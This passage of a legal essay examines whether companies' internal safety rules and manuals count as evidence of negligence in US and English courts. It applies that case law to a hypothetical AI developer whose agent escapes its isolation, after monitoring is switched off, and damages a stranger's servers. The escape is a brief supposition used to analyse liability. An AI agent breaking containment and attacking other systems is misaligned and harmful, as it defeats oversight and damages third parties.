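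Lower courts have treated the old rule as still in force after *Riverside*. In *Taylor v. O'Neil* (2016), the Norfolk Circuit Court quoted an earlier decision calling the exclusion "well settled" and noted that *Riverside* had distinguished training materials from policies. A 2025 opinion of the Court of Appeals of Virginia describes a trial judge excluding a health department manual on private wells because the agency's internal guidelines could not establish the standard of care.

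Excluding such a rule doesn't always defeat the plaintiff. In *James Lee v. Jason Carr* (Court of Appeals of Virginia, 2025), a firefighter drove a 54,000-pound rescue truck into an intersection without being able to see the traffic light or the cross traffic. The trial judge excluded a fire department directive telling drivers to stop completely at red lights. The jury still found gross negligence. The trial judge set that finding aside, but the appeals court restored it. The appeals court also vacated the $500,000 award because of an unrelated error about a medical witness.

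| Approach | States | What the judge asks about the rule | What the jury hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit | Indiana, Michigan, Florida, California | Is it relevant, and is it more helpful than prejudicial? | The rule, and preferably an instruction that it is not the legal standard |
| Exclude if stricter than the law | New York | Does it clearly ask for more than reasonable care? | The rule, unless the answer is yes |
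| Exclude | Virginia; Wisconsin in a 1968 decision | Is it the company's own rule, offered against it by an outsider to show the standard of care? | Other evidence of the standard |

California matters because several large AI developers are headquartered there. Plaintiff Magazine's *The admissibility of a defendant's written policies and procedures* quotes a 1954 California decision that treats an employer's regulations as "some evidence of his belief as to the standard of care required."

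### The case for exclusion

Courts give three reasons for keeping company rules from the jury:

1. The standard of care is objective, so a company's own rule is irrelevant to it.
2. Jurors who see the rule will treat it as the law.
3. If plaintiffs can use strict rules against the companies that wrote them, companies will stop writing them.

A company's rule may require more or less than the law does. The irrelevance argument starts from this accepted point, which shows only that the rule can't conclusively establish what reasonable care is. Courts also let witnesses testify even though they may be mistaken. A company's rule would be irrelevant only if it gave jurors no information about what a careful company does.

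The best-known reply is *Hurley v. Connecticut Co.* (1934), in which Connecticut's highest court held that a streetcar company's rules for its drivers at least show what the company thought "necessary or desirable for the protection of the public". In *Marolla v. American Family Mutual Insurance* (1968), the Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted this as a good statement of the majority view among the states, then rejected that view. Marolla was a railroad worker whose track car had collided with an automobile. The automobile driver's insurer wanted to use the railroad's rule on crossings to show that Marolla was partly to blame, but the court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the rule.

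The Wisconsin court's main reason was the unequal treatment that Justice Hooker had objected to in 1904. The court thought it obvious that Marolla's liability should be the same whether he was on the tracks of a company with this rule, with a rule that he must always stop, or with no rule at all. The court was right that the legal standard should be the same, but the evidence can still differ. An injured person who has an eyewitness may win where one without an eyewitness would lose, though the law treats them alike. The court also said that a safety rule shared by nearly a whole industry would present a different problem.

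The words "or desirable" are a weakness in *Hurley*, however. A company may think a precaution desirable without thinking that reasonable care requires it. In that case, its rule is evidence that the precaution would help, but much weaker evidence that leaving it out was careless.

In some cases, though, jurors may have little besides company rules to help them judge what was prudent. The Wisconsin court quoted a 1964 decision, *Current v. Columbia Gas*, in which a Kentucky court asked how jurors could know what "an ordinarily prudent astronaut" would do in a space flight. The Kentucky court concluded that company rules should be admissible when the activity lies outside common experience. The Wisconsin judges found this reasoning attractive and accepted that driving a track car was such an activity, but they still excluded the rule.

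The worry about jurors has more evidence behind it. In *Pullen*, jurors saw a diagram full of cones that the road crew did not need. In the subway case, an expert read the transit authority's rules aloud, which gave them added authority. The Indiana court ordered a new trial in the Wal-Mart case because a bad instruction invited this confusion. But that is a reason to give better instructions. The New York jury in the railroad case heard that rule 103 could not help the driver if it was stricter than reasonable prudence required, and the state's highest court thought this was enough. Courts rely on such instructions for many other kinds of evidence. The risk of confusion justifies excluding a rule that proves little, but it is a poor reason to exclude a rule that is the most informative evidence in the case.

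The most vivid argument courts give for exclusion is that admitting strict rules as evidence would discourage people from adopting them. *Fonda*, the 1898 Minnesota decision on which the Virginia court relied, says that the more careful a man is in adopting rules, "the worse he is off", so he would naturally decide not to have any. In *Roller v. Jane* (1997), the Albemarle Circuit Court, a Virginia trial court, reasoned that organizations would adopt the lowest standard that the law allows.

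The Virginia and Wisconsin opinions give no example of a company that dropped a rule for this reason. New York's version began as a remark in *Longacre* (1923), a case about a child who jumped from a moving streetcar. The judge took it from a lawyer's argument, and the same court later described it as unnecessary to the decision. Having no rules is also risky. The New York court noted in *Danbois* that a railroad's failure to adopt suitable rules had itself been evidence of negligence in many cases. If a statute requires a developer to publish a safety framework, the developer can weaken its promises but can't avoid making any.

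Companies seem more likely to respond by writing vaguer rules than by writing none. The lawyers in USLAW point out that a manager told to "regularly inspect the floor" can truthfully say she followed the policy, while one told to walk the store every three hours breaks it by taking a late lunch. They recommend balancing clear directions against protection from lawsuits. This supports part of the courts' prediction, since staff may be less careful if their instructions are less exact. However, it shows only what lawyers advise, not what companies do.

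The argument also fits New York's rule better than Virginia's, because it supports excluding only rules that go beyond the law, and Virginia excludes the others too. A company gains little by dropping a rule that matches reasonable care, because it still has to take the same care. Excluding rules at trial also doesn't remove all of a company's fears. Virginia courts had been excluding private rules for a century when Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Med-mal plaintiff to get hospital X-ray policy* (2016) quoted a hospital lawyer who warned that hospitals would "reduce or even eliminate" policies if they had to hand them to a plaintiff before trial.

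*Fonda* compared the use of company rules to the use of repairs made after an accident, which courts generally exclude as proof of earlier carelessness. The comparison is imperfect because a company may learn something from an accident that it could not have known before, whereas a safety rule written beforehand shows what the company had already thought of.

### How a judge can tell that a rule is too strict

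New York's test has its own problem, because a judge can't say that a rule requires more than reasonable care without knowing how much care is reasonable. But the plaintiff offers the rule because the parties disagree about that, and the rule would add nothing if the judge already knew the answer.

The New York opinions give little guidance on how to escape this circularity. In *Gilson*, the majority declared in one sentence that the flashlight guideline went beyond ordinary care. In *Branham*, the Appellate Division said the same of aisle checks every 15 to 20 minutes but did not say how often a careful cinema would check. The film was about three hours long and the showing had sold out, so it isn't obvious that such checks were excessive.

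Sometimes another source of law determines whether a rule is stricter than the law. In *Sherman*, statutes on selling alcohol limited what the store owed to people injured by a drunk driver, so a manual could not add to it. The *Gilson* majority had likewise decided, for separate policy reasons, that theater owners need not escort infirm patrons. If the law imposes no duty to do something, a rule requiring it is stricter than the law.

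A judge can sometimes also tell from a rule's wording alone that it is stricter than the law. In *Lesser v. Manhattan and Bronx Surface Transit Operating Authority* (1990), the New York Appellate Division excluded rules telling bus drivers to "make every effort" to keep steps clear of snow and to "take every precaution" for people's safety. Reasonable care does not require every possible precaution. Winters (1959), in *The Evidentiary Value of Defendant's Safety Rules in a Negligence Action*, distinguishes rules that set a degree of care, such as "extreme caution" on a certain curve, from rules that prescribe a particular action. A prescribed action is much harder to compare with the legal standard. For example, whether reasonable care requires a cinema to check its aisles every 15 minutes depends on how crowded and dark it is, how often people sit in the aisles, and what an employee costs.

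The New York test makes most sense if the judge asks only whether a reasonable juror could find that ordinary care required as much as the rule does. If no reasonable juror could, the judge excludes the rule. Otherwise, the jury sees it along with the *Danbois* instruction and decides whether it demands more than ordinary care. The judge then needs only a rough upper limit and doesn't have to work out the standard of care in advance. This reading also fits the phrase "as matter of law", though it makes *Branham* hard to defend.

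Even a rough upper limit is hard to find for AI. A judge has some idea of how theaters and buses operate, but probably doesn't know how closely a careful developer watches an agent that can break into computers. Custom can't help if developers have no settled practice. The judge could hear experts before trial, but they would be arguing about the question the jury is supposed to answer. A judge who remains unsure should admit the rule under the limited test, but one who follows *Branham* more closely might exclude it just because it sounds demanding.

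### D's promise in three states

Suppose that the owner of the damaged servers offers D's promise of isolation and continuous monitoring as evidence of what reasonable care required.

In Indiana, the jury would probably see the promise, along with an instruction that it isn't the legal standard.

In New York, D would ask the judge to exclude the promise as stricter than the law. The judge might treat its two parts separately, since the subway case concerned only portions of a set of rules. Isolation could look like the minimum for testing a model that can hack, while continuous monitoring might look more ambitious. But "continuous" is less extreme than "every precaution", because software can watch a test without a break. Unless D could show that no reasonable juror would require such monitoring, the better course under *Danbois* would be to admit the whole promise and let the jury consider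 how strict it is. The New York Appellate Division's *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005) left open whether a plaintiff who had relied on a strict rule could use it, but the server owner had never read D's framework.

A Virginia court would probably exclude the promise, however modest it was. The owner could fairly distinguish *Godsey*, which concerned rules intended only for a company's own employees, because D published its framework for everyone to read. But the guidelines in *Pullen* came from a highway department publication, and the court still treated them as private rules because nobody in the accident had known of them or relied on them. An expert might be able to cite D's framework as one basis for an opinion. KPM Law's *Your Company's Policies, Procedures and Safety Rules* lists expert reliance as a possible exception, citing *Riverside*, though the materials in that case were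 not company policies. The same exclusion would hurt D if it had kept the monitoring on, because D could not show jurors its framework to prove that it had been careful.

The choice of state therefore matters most if the owner has little evidence besides the broken promise. An Indiana jury might find D negligent based on that promise and the facts of the escape, while a Virginia judge might not let the case reach a jury. If an expert can explain, without relying on D's framework, why careful developers monitor such tests, the owner has a case in all three states. In New York, a lawyer with such an expert might prefer not to offer the framework as evidence, since an appeals court could decide that it was stricter than the law requires and overturn the verdict.

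## Company manuals in railroad, trucking, hospital and police cases

After a court admits a company's rule as evidence, jurors still have to decide how much it proves. Decisions about streetcars, trucks, hospitals and the police help explain why that can range from almost nothing to a great deal.

### Streetcar and bus rules

In *Stevens v. Boston Elevated Railway Company* (1904), Charles Stevens was driving a carriage in a funeral when a streetcar came up from behind and struck a front wheel and one of the horses. The plaintiff relied on Rule 83 in the company's rule book, which told drivers to sound the gong when passing other vehicles. Everyone agreed that the streetcar's driver hadn't. A judge sitting without a jury admitted the rule as evidence and awarded Stevens's estate $2,500 for his suffering and $4,000 for his death. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the decision.

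The court reasoned that a company has to work out how to run its streetcars safely, and that its drivers must obey the rules it gives them. A driver who disobeys is negligent towards his employer, and the court saw no reason to treat that negligence as irrelevant to the man he hit. It added that a company's precautions are some evidence of what the company thinks other people's safety requires.

The argument about obedience is incomplete, because an employee can disobey his employer without endangering anyone else, as when a driver ignores a rule about polishing the brass. The gong rule was persuasive because it covered exactly what the driver was doing, ringing the gong took almost no effort, and the rule's purpose was to warn people in the way. The same rule forbade unnecessary ringing and called for as little noise as possible outside churches during services. The company had evidently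 considered when the gong would be a nuisance, and it still wanted drivers to ring it when they passed a carriage.

In *Sullivan v. Richmond Light & Railroad* (1908), a New York Appellate Division case, a streetcar ran down a child while an eighteen-year-old clerk, the superintendent's son, was driving. A company rule forbade drivers to hand over the controls to anyone except a student under instruction. The company objected that the rule demanded more than the law did and that a young child couldn't have relied on it. The court upheld the judgment for the child because the rule's purpose was to avoid "just such accidents as occurred here." Later New York decisions on company rules stricter than the law make *Sullivan* a doubtful guide to the state's law today, but the close match between the rule and the accident would still impress a jury in another state.

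The Chicago Transit Authority's rules were more elaborate, but they were less useful in court. In 1995, one of its buses turned left and hit Daniel Bulger as he crossed the street. The jury found for Bulger but halved his damages because he had also been careless. The jury instructions quoted the authority's defensive driving guide and its procedures for left turns and intersections. Each instruction used the standard Illinois wording for breaches of statutes and regulations, telling jurors that the rule was "in force" and that they could consider a violation in deciding whether anyone was negligent. In closing argument, Bulger's lawyer went through the traffic laws, then added three internal rules to the list.

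An Illinois appeals court ordered a new trial, partly because of these instructions and partly because jurors had heard about the driver's retraining after the accident. The standard wording was only for rules with the force of law, and no legislature or regulator had adopted the rules in this case. The court also thought the rules read like guidebooks, and a long guide to good driving is bound to contain advice that a reasonably careful driver sometimes doesn't follow. Jurors also had less need of the rules because the judge had properly told them that the Illinois Vehicle Code already required drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians.

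### A trucking company's inspection schedule

Detailed federal safety regulations set a minimum for trucking companies, which their manuals can exceed. In *FFE Transportation Services, Inc. v. Larry Fulgham and Debra Fulgham*, which the Texas Supreme Court decided in December 2004, Larry Fulgham was hauling packaged meat through Kentucky in FFE's refrigerated trailer. As he left an interstate on a curved ramp, the assembly connecting the trailer to his tractor broke loose, and both vehicles overturned. Fulgham and his wife blamed rusty or loose bolts and poor inspections. Federal regulations required an inspection once a year, while FFE's policy was to inspect every sixty days and look for loose bolts and excessive rust.

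The Fulghams needed evidence of how a reasonably careful operator would inspect such a trailer. Their safety expert, Jim Mallory, knew of no industry standard and considered sixty days a reasonable inspection interval because FFE had chosen it. The trial judge kept this opinion from the jury and ended the case once the Fulghams had presented their evidence.

The Texas Supreme Court agreed that the Fulghams had no useful expert evidence on the standard of care. Ordinary people may notice a rusty bolt, but they don't know when the rust makes a trailer dangerous, and they couldn't learn that from FFE's policy "taken alone". The Fulghams still had a chance, because the court left a lower court to decide whether the judge should have admitted Mallory's opinion.

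Mallory's reasoning was circular because he used FFE's policy to establish the standard and then judged FFE by that standard. He would have done better to explain how quickly such bolts loosen, or how often other fleets check them. FFE's schedule could then have confirmed that frequent inspections were practical.

The federal minimum helped FFE because the company could say it inspected about six times as often as the regulations required. But a minimum doesn't prove that anything beyond it is optional, and the court did not hold that one inspection a year would have been enough.

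Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read the decision. According to a survey of bank policies published by JD Supra, it settles that company policies aren't evidence of the standard of care in Texas. But the words "taken alone" suggest a narrower reading, in which a policy can't establish the standard of care by itself but an expert may still be able to use it. The same survey describes a 2010 decision in which a Texas appeals court let an expert use a manufacturer's internal quality reports to explain why a part had failed, though the parties later agreed to have the judgment vacated in part.

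### Hospital rules and expert witnesses

Dorrence Darling, eighteen, broke his leg in a college football game. A doctor at the local hospital put the leg in a plaster cast. Darling was soon in great pain, and his toes swelled, darkened and went cold. Two weeks later he moved to another hospital, where surgeons could not save the leg and amputated it below the knee. In the Illinois Supreme Court case *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), his side argued that state licensing regulations, national accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws defined what the hospital had to do. The hospital answered that it only had to provide the care customary among hospitals in its community.

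The court rejected both arguments. It compared all three kinds of document to evidence of custom. Such evidence can help jurors decide what was feasible and what a defendant knew or should have known, but it doesn't settle what reasonable care required. The court upheld a judgment of $110,000.

The hospital's bylaws carried more weight because state regulators and the accreditation standards also gave hospitals some responsibility for patients' care. The hospital therefore couldn't present the bylaws as an unusual aspiration, though it maintained that it had no power to direct a doctor's treatment. D would be in a similar position if regulators and other developers had also called for continuous monitoring.

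As in *Meyers*, the plaintiff in a medical case usually also needs an expert to tell the jury what competent professionals do. The Texas court quoted a 1982 federal decision, *Titchnell*, for the point that a doctor can break an ambitious hospital's rules and still give better care than the profession requires. According to JD Supra, a Virginia trial judge said in 1999 that a single hospital's policies were unlikely to prove the custom of a whole profession, and that professional organizations would probably be a better source.

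Justice Mosk of the California Supreme Court wrote, in a passage quoted by Plaintiff Magazine, that hospital policies can reflect professional practice more reliably than expert witnesses do. A hospital writes a policy to guide future treatment, whereas an expert may be justifying past treatment for a lawsuit. That is an advantage, but jurors may still need an expert to say whether the policy is typical.

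### Police manuals in California

Mosk had also written the California Supreme Court's opinion in *Grudt v. City of Los Angeles* (1970). Shortly after midnight, plainclothes officers in an unmarked car tried to stop John Grudt, a 55-year-old carpenter who was slightly hard of hearing. He kept driving, perhaps because he thought they were robbers. Two more plainclothes officers intercepted him, and one rapped on his window with the muzzle of a loaded shotgun. The officers said that Grudt then drove at them. A driver who had stopped beside Grudt said that Grudt's car hadn't moved before the first shot. Both officers fired, and Grudt died within seconds.

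The trial judge refused to let jurors consider whether the officers had been negligent, and struck from evidence the police firearms manual, which allowed deadly force only when it was necessary to save someone from death or grave injury. The California Supreme Court reversed both rulings. It held that the manual was admissible because an employer's safety rule reflects an informed judgment about which precautions are practical, as the court had said earlier in *Dillenbeck*, and because an employee's failure to follow such a rule is evidence of negligence "regardless of its substance".

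The better reason to treat internal rules as evidence of the standard of care is that they reflect informed judgment. A police department knows a good deal about when officers need to shoot, so its restrictions on shooting can help jurors who know very little about the subject. If a rule's substance made no difference, breaking a pointless or extravagant rule would count against an employee as much as breaking a sensible one.

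Nine years later, the California Supreme Court gave police manuals much more force in *Peterson v. City of Long Beach* (1979). An officer responding to a mistaken burglary report had shot Roland Peterson in the head as he ran from his own apartment. By four votes to three, the court held that the city's police manual was a regulation of a public entity, so breaking it raised a presumption of negligence that the officer would have to rebut under California Evidence Code section 669. The trial court had called the firearms rules guidelines, but the majority pointed to commands such as "An officer shall not discharge a firearm". The dissenters feared that departments would stop writing restrictive rules. The American Civil Liberties Union, which supported Peterson's parents, had given the court the same warning.

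California has since removed this presumption. Under California Evidence Code § 669.1, a state or local government's manual for its employees doesn't count as a statute, ordinance or regulation unless the government has formally adopted it as one. The section doesn't change the rules on admissibility, so a manual can still be evidence, as in *Grudt*. The current version dates from 1987 and applies only to government employers, but a private company's document is even less likely to count as a regulation. In California, the server owner could probably show jurors D's framework, but D's breach of it would not by itself create a presumption of negligence.

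### The District of Columbia's national standard

Courts in the District of Columbia also admit internal rules, but they have been demanding about what else a plaintiff must prove. The D.C. Court of Appeals' *Clark v. District of Columbia* (1997) concerned K.F., a fourteen-year-old in a juvenile detention home. The home's suicide prevention plan had three levels:

- "Warning" required staff to check on a child four times an hour.
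- "Watch", for children who had made current threats, required staff to keep the child in sight at all times.
- "Alert", for children who had recently attempted suicide or made a suicidal gesture, also required a staff member to stay close by.

K.F. threatened to kill himself and tied a sheet around his neck, but staff put him on the lowest level, and the psychiatrist agreed. The log recorded a check at 12:45 p.m. Seven minutes later, a staff member found him hanging from a window bar, and he died the next day.

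The rule fit the harm very closely, and the court thought that the plan might well be admissible, but it upheld the trial judge's decision to end the case without a verdict on this claim. K.F.'s mother had to show that the rule the staff had broken matched a national standard of care. Her expert, who regulated juvenile detention in New Jersey, said that the staff had fallen below the standard, but he didn't say which comparable institutions followed the rule or identify a recognized standard that contained it. In an earlier case about metal detectors, the court had wanted evidence such as the percentage of comparable institutions that used them.

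This approach can keep a strong case from reaching a jury. The home had decided how closely to watch children in K.F.'s condition, and jurors could reasonably have asked why its staff didn't watch K.F. that closely. But plaintiffs can sometimes meet the requirement. In a case about a prisoner who hanged himself in the city jail, the D.C. Court of Appeals reversed a trial judge who had found no proof of a national standard.

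The expert was less convincing in *Robinson v. Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority* (2014), which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided under District of Columbia law. Darlene Robinson broke her leg when a bus braked for a stop sign. The driver admitted that he hadn't checked his mirror before setting off, though the transit authority's procedures required it. When asked where the national standard came from, Robinson's expert traced the research behind it to the Code of Hammurabi and the book of Deuteronomy. The jury awarded Robinson $404,713, but the trial judge set the verdict aside.

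The appeals court doubted that jurors needed an expert to tell them whether a driver should check on passengers, but Robinson had not raised that objection in time. Her claim about the mirror also failed because the driver would have set off exactly as he did even if he had looked. By her own account, he would have seen her holding a handrail, and her expert had said that holding on to something was enough. A second procedure called for smooth stops, but the District's law does not make a bus company liable for ordinary jolts.

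D could make the same argument if a person watching the monitor would have seen only normal test activity until the agent escaped.

### What makes a rule persuasive

These decisions suggest five questions about a rule: how much accident experience it is based on, whom it instructs, how specific it is, whether it guards against the harm that happened, and whether others follow a similar rule. No court combines these questions into a formula, and a rule can be admissible even if not every answer favors it.

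Accident experience has the least direct support in the opinions, since none of these courts asked how many accidents had led to a rule. But a rule can hardly reflect an informed judgment unless the employer had some source of information, and past accidents are the most obvious source.

The rule's audience mattered a great deal in *Yarborough v. City of Springfield* (2016), an Illinois Appellate Court order that the state's courts generally can't treat as precedent. Eric Jones drowned at a city beach where one lifeguard was responsible for both the diving area and the water next to it. A month earlier, after a complaint about supervision, a city manager had written to the beach managers that every area in use must have a guard. State regulations required only one lifeguard per hundred bathers, which he considered too lax. A jury awarded $525,000 after a reduction for Jones's own fault. The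 appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury should not have seen the memo. The memo might have helped show that the lifeguards had deliberately ignored an instruction, but none of the lifeguards who testified about it had seen it.

That is a good reason not to judge the lifeguards by the memo, but a weaker reason to keep the memo out of a case against the city, whose manager thought the beach needed more supervision and whose staff apparently never heard about it. Similarly, if the engineer who switched off D's monitoring had never read the framework, the promise would be little evidence that the engineer was careless. But jurors might wonder why D made a safety promise to the public without telling the people who ran its tests.

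The same court order distinguished *Darling* as a medical case. It also rejected an Illinois decision that had let jurors consider the violation of a police order, because that decision had omitted words when quoting an earlier opinion and so changed its meaning. An Illinois court might therefore have to decide whether D's framework is more like hospital bylaws or a bus driver's handbook. The hospital comparison seems better because, although most jurors are familiar with buses turning left, very few have seen anyone test a cyber-capable AI agent.

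### A safety framework and an escalation rule

A developer may also have a content-escalation rule, which sets out what staff should do when a user's conversation with a chatbot suggests that someone is in danger. Suppose that D runs a chatbot and that, under its internal rule, a reviewer who sees a credible threat to kill someone must tell a supervisor within an hour, and the supervisor must decide that day whether to call the police. A reviewer reads such a threat and does nothing, and the user attacks the person named.

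| Feature | D's promise to isolate and monitor tests | D's rule on threats |
|---|---|---|
| Accident experience | Weak | Moderate |
| Instructions to the staff involved | Mixed | Strong |
| Specific wording | Fairly strong | Strong |
| Match with the harm | Mixed | Strong |
| Similar rules elsewhere | Needs proof | Needs proof |

D's framework rests on little accident history because developers wrote such documents mainly to prevent catastrophes that haven't happened, and relied on tests and forecasts instead. A test can still be good evidence of danger. If D's own evaluation showed that the model could break into servers, D didn't need to wait for a break-in. D also wrote the framework for the public and its own management as much as for the engineers running a test, so the owner would want to find the internal instructions that put the promise into practice.

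D's objection that its framework was about catastrophes has some merit, but a court should consider how the harm happened as well as how large it was. Isolation and monitoring are meant to keep an agent from getting out and attacking other systems, which is what this agent did. D's promise is also more specific than many frameworks because it names the safeguards and the tests that need them.

A court as strict as the one in K.F.'s case would want to know how many comparable developers continuously monitor this kind of test. Expert testimony on that question would help the owner more than another promise from D.

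The threat rule is much closer to a hospital protocol. Like the nursing home's order about vomiting in *Meyers*, it requires a particular employee to take a specific action by a deadline when a specific event occurs. It also resembles the duty the court described in *Darling*, where jurors could find that nurses should have recognized the danger to the leg, told the doctor, and gone to the hospital authorities if he did nothing. The threat rule is meant to prevent the kind of attack that occurred. D's reviewers may have handled enough threats to know which ones need attention, though the plaintiff would have to prove that from D's records.

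However, K.F.'s case shows the risk of relying on a detailed protocol alone. The victim would probably need expert testimony on how other companies handle threats, which could be hard to get if those companies keep their rules private. The victim would also face a question about duty, because a user carried out the attack. The server owner mostly avoids that question because D's own agent damaged the servers. According to JD Supra, Texas courts have repeatedly held that an internal policy can't create a duty of care where the law imposes none.

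The rule's wording also leaves a problem with causation, because it requires the supervisor to make a decision but not to call the police. If D's supervisors had seen similar threats before and usually decided against calling, D could argue that the reviewer's silence made no difference. The victim's lawyer would therefore need the records of those earlier decisions as well as the rule.

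## English and Commonwealth courts

American judges' concern about how jurors will use a company's rule matters less in England, where a judge usually decides a negligence case alone. Legislation there reserves civil juries mainly for claims of fraud, malicious prosecution and false imprisonment. Juries still hear some injury cases in parts of Canada and Australia, but trial by judge is much more common across the Commonwealth. A judge sitting alone has to read a document to rule on whether it is admissible, so excluding it afterwards achieves little. The parties therefore argue about how much weight the rule deserves, and the judge decides that question in a written judgment that an appeal court can review.

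### The Navy's rules on drink

Terence Barrett, a naval airman, died in January 1988 after celebrating his thirtieth birthday at a Royal Navy base in northern Norway. *Sailor most to blame for own death* (Magrath, 1995) reports that he drank at least four ciders, nine double rums and a vodka in less than three hours. He passed out, and his colleagues carried him to his cabin, where he choked on his vomit. The Queen's Regulations required officers "actively to discourage drunkenness", and the senior officer at the base later pleaded guilty at a court martial to breaking that rule. The trial judge found the Navy negligent, partly because it had not enforced its own standards. He awarded Barrett's widow £160,651, after deducting a quarter for her husband's share of the fault.

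The Court of Appeal took a different view in *Barrett v Ministry of Defence* (1994). Lord Justice Beldam thought the trial judge was wrong to treat the regulations like the Highway Code or a pamphlet on factory safety, because their purpose was to preserve discipline. He also held that the Navy had no duty to stop an adult from drinking too much. It became responsible for Barrett only when he collapsed and his colleagues took charge of him. They didn't call for medical help or supervise him properly, so his widow received £71,400, a third of the full loss.

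Beldam's point about duty is stronger than his point about discipline. The regulation also required officers to act to prevent "possible injury or fatality" (reproduced in *Barrett v. the United Kingdom*, European Commission of Human Rights, 1997). That sounds like a safety rule, even if it appears in a disciplinary code.

A standing order on treating drunks is closer to the kind of rule D broke. It required staff to look at a collapsed man every few minutes. After the first hour, the duty watch checked on Barrett only three times before his cabin mate found him at about 2.40 a.m. The Navy accepted that it had a duty of care by then, so the order could help a judge decide what the duty required. But the Navy's own inquiry called the standing orders' guidance inadequate, which suggests that staff could have followed it and still been careless.

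A promise to a particular person can matter more than a general policy. In *Calvert v William Hill* (2008), a gambler sued a bookmaker that had a responsible gambling policy. The High Court refused to recognise a general duty to protect problem gamblers from themselves, but it found a narrower duty because the company had told Calvert it would stop taking his bets. His claim still failed because he would probably have gambled the money away elsewhere. D made no promise to the server owner, who must rely on the ordinary duty not to damage other people's property.

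### Hospital protocols and clinical guidelines

English judges have most often weighed written rules against professional judgment in medical cases. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what they did, even if other doctors disagree. The House of Lords limited this rule in *Bolitho* (1997) (quoted in *Luc Jones v Taunton and Somerset NHS Foundation Trust*). A doctor does not escape liability just by calling experts who approve of the treatment, because the judge can reject their opinion if it has no logical basis.

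Under these tests, a doctor can depart from a guideline without being negligent. The British Orthopaedic Association's *Clinical guidelines and the standard of care* describes a surgeon who performed another keyhole operation on a patient's knee, although the patient arguably did not meet the criteria in national guidelines. The trial judge found that the surgeon was outside the mainstream but had the support of a reasonable body of orthopaedic surgeons, and an appeal judge upheld that conclusion.

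Hospitals also write their own guidelines, and these can be worse than the national ones. In *O'Brien v Guy's & St Thomas' NHS* (2022), an intensive care doctor chose a dose for a patient with a worsening infection. The claimant's expert called the dose illogical. The hospital cited its in-house guidelines and an expert who supported the dose. Parklane Plowden's *Clinical Guidelines on the Test for Breach of Duty* explains that the guideline was flawed, but that the doctor had adapted it sensibly. His judgment therefore passed both the *Bolam* and *Bolitho* tests.

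That reasoning protects a doctor's judgment, not the hospital's guidelines. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Clinical guidelines and the law of negligence* points out that a hospital trust cannot set its own standard of care by writing its own guidelines. The Michigan court also worried that a company could protect itself with a bad rule.

In a 2026 case, *LXLP*, hospital staff departed from guidance by mistakenly leaving out antibiotics, so the departure could not be described as a doctor's considered decision. Mr Justice Kimblin still held that failing to follow guidance was not in itself a breach of duty. Bevan Brittan's *LXLP v St George’s University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* quotes his remark that "no element of guidance is a rule." Hill Dickinson's *Key learnings from LXLP -v- St George’s University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* adds that the court preferred national guidance as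 the best available evidence, and that care consistent with it was not negligent even if it differed from the hospital's local policy.

If respected outside guidance allowed short tests without continuous monitoring, D could argue that its test was reasonable even though an employee had switched off the monitoring by mistake. Without such guidance, D would need evidence that responsible developers run tests like this one, and a judge could still ask whether their practice made sense. *Bolam* is also a test for skilled professional judgment, so it fits an engineer's choice between two containment methods better than an unexplained decision to turn off a safeguard.

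Huffer (2021), in *Clinical Negligence Case Update October 2021*, describes an ingenious argument for avoiding the *Bolam* test. A claimant cited an earlier judge's remark that the test protects doctors who lag behind the times but "cannot serve those who know better". The claimant argued that the hospital trust's 2004 protocol showed it knew better than the practices it was now citing in its defence. But a hospital can write a stricter protocol without having learned anything new. In cases about employers, English courts have examined the difference between knowing more and being more cautious.

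### Employers who know more about a risk

The leading statement comes from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), in which a factory worker died of cancer after years of contact with oil. The company's doctor knew of the danger, but the company did not warn its workers properly. Mr Justice Swanwick held that an employer may generally follow a recognised practice unless it is clearly bad. But an employer must keep up with developing knowledge, and one with "greater than average knowledge of the risks" may have to take more than the usual precautions.

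The UK Supreme Court considered this principle in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011), a case about noise in knitting factories. In 1972, a government code had set a limit of 90 decibels for an eight-hour day, while warning that this would not remove all risk. Mrs Baker had worked for 18 years at about 85 decibels and lost some of her hearing. The trial judge held that ordinary employers could rely on the code until the late 1980s. But he found that managers at two companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, understood the danger below 90 decibels well enough by 1983 that the companies should have had protection in place by the start of 1985.

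The evidence included internal documents. In 1983, Courtaulds' legal department and medical officer strongly recommended hearing protectors for workers exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. A Pretty Polly memorandum from December 1982 advised that a company wanting no risk should expose nobody to more than 80 decibels over an eight-hour day, and included a table of the percentage of workers likely to suffer damage at different levels. The trial judge admitted that it was unattractive for companies with safety departments to be "worse off than those who wallow in relative ignorance", but thought this was inevitable under a test based on each employer's understanding.

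Lord Mance disagreed. The two companies had discovered nothing beyond the published material. They had only formed a stricter view of what to do about it, and he thought the trial judge was blaming them "for ploughing a lone furrow but not doing so deeply enough." In his opinion, extra diligence should raise an employer's standard only if it produces relevant new knowledge. Lord Dyson thought it was enough that the companies had come to see the official limit as unacceptable. Lord Mance did not have a majority on this point, so the trial judge's finding against the two companies stood.

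Mrs Baker lost because the trial judge had found that her employer, part of a different group, had only average knowledge. An engineer in that group had written in 1984 that company policy was to treat 85 decibels as the threshold. The judge found that no such policy existed, and that the engineer had probably misunderstood a colleague who wanted a margin of safety below 90.

Suppose D's researchers publish a test in which the agent broke out of its isolation once in every fifty runs. Under either Lord Mance's or Lord Dyson's approach, D's knowledge of that risk could oblige it to do more than a developer that did not know about it. D's promise of continuous monitoring, however, is a decision about precautions, and Lord Mance would not raise D's standard of care because of that decision alone. Under Lord Dyson's approach, the promise would count for more if D had made it because its managers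 had concluded that unmonitored tests were unacceptably dangerous, but not if D had made it to reassure customers.

Once D publishes its research, a careful competitor should know the result, and D's knowledge may no longer be greater than average. The ordinary standard then rises for everyone. If D keeps the result private, the extra knowledge counts against D alone. This gives developers some reason to publish, but also a reason not to run the test at all. A developer that avoids the test still risks liability, because *Stokes* covers what an employer ought to know as well as what it does know.

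*Stokes* and *Baker* are about employers, who have long owed their workers special duties. A court would have to extend their reasoning to D and a stranger, but that seems a small step if D already owes the stranger a duty of care. It is hard to see why a reasonable developer could ignore a danger it has measured just because the likely victim is not its employee.

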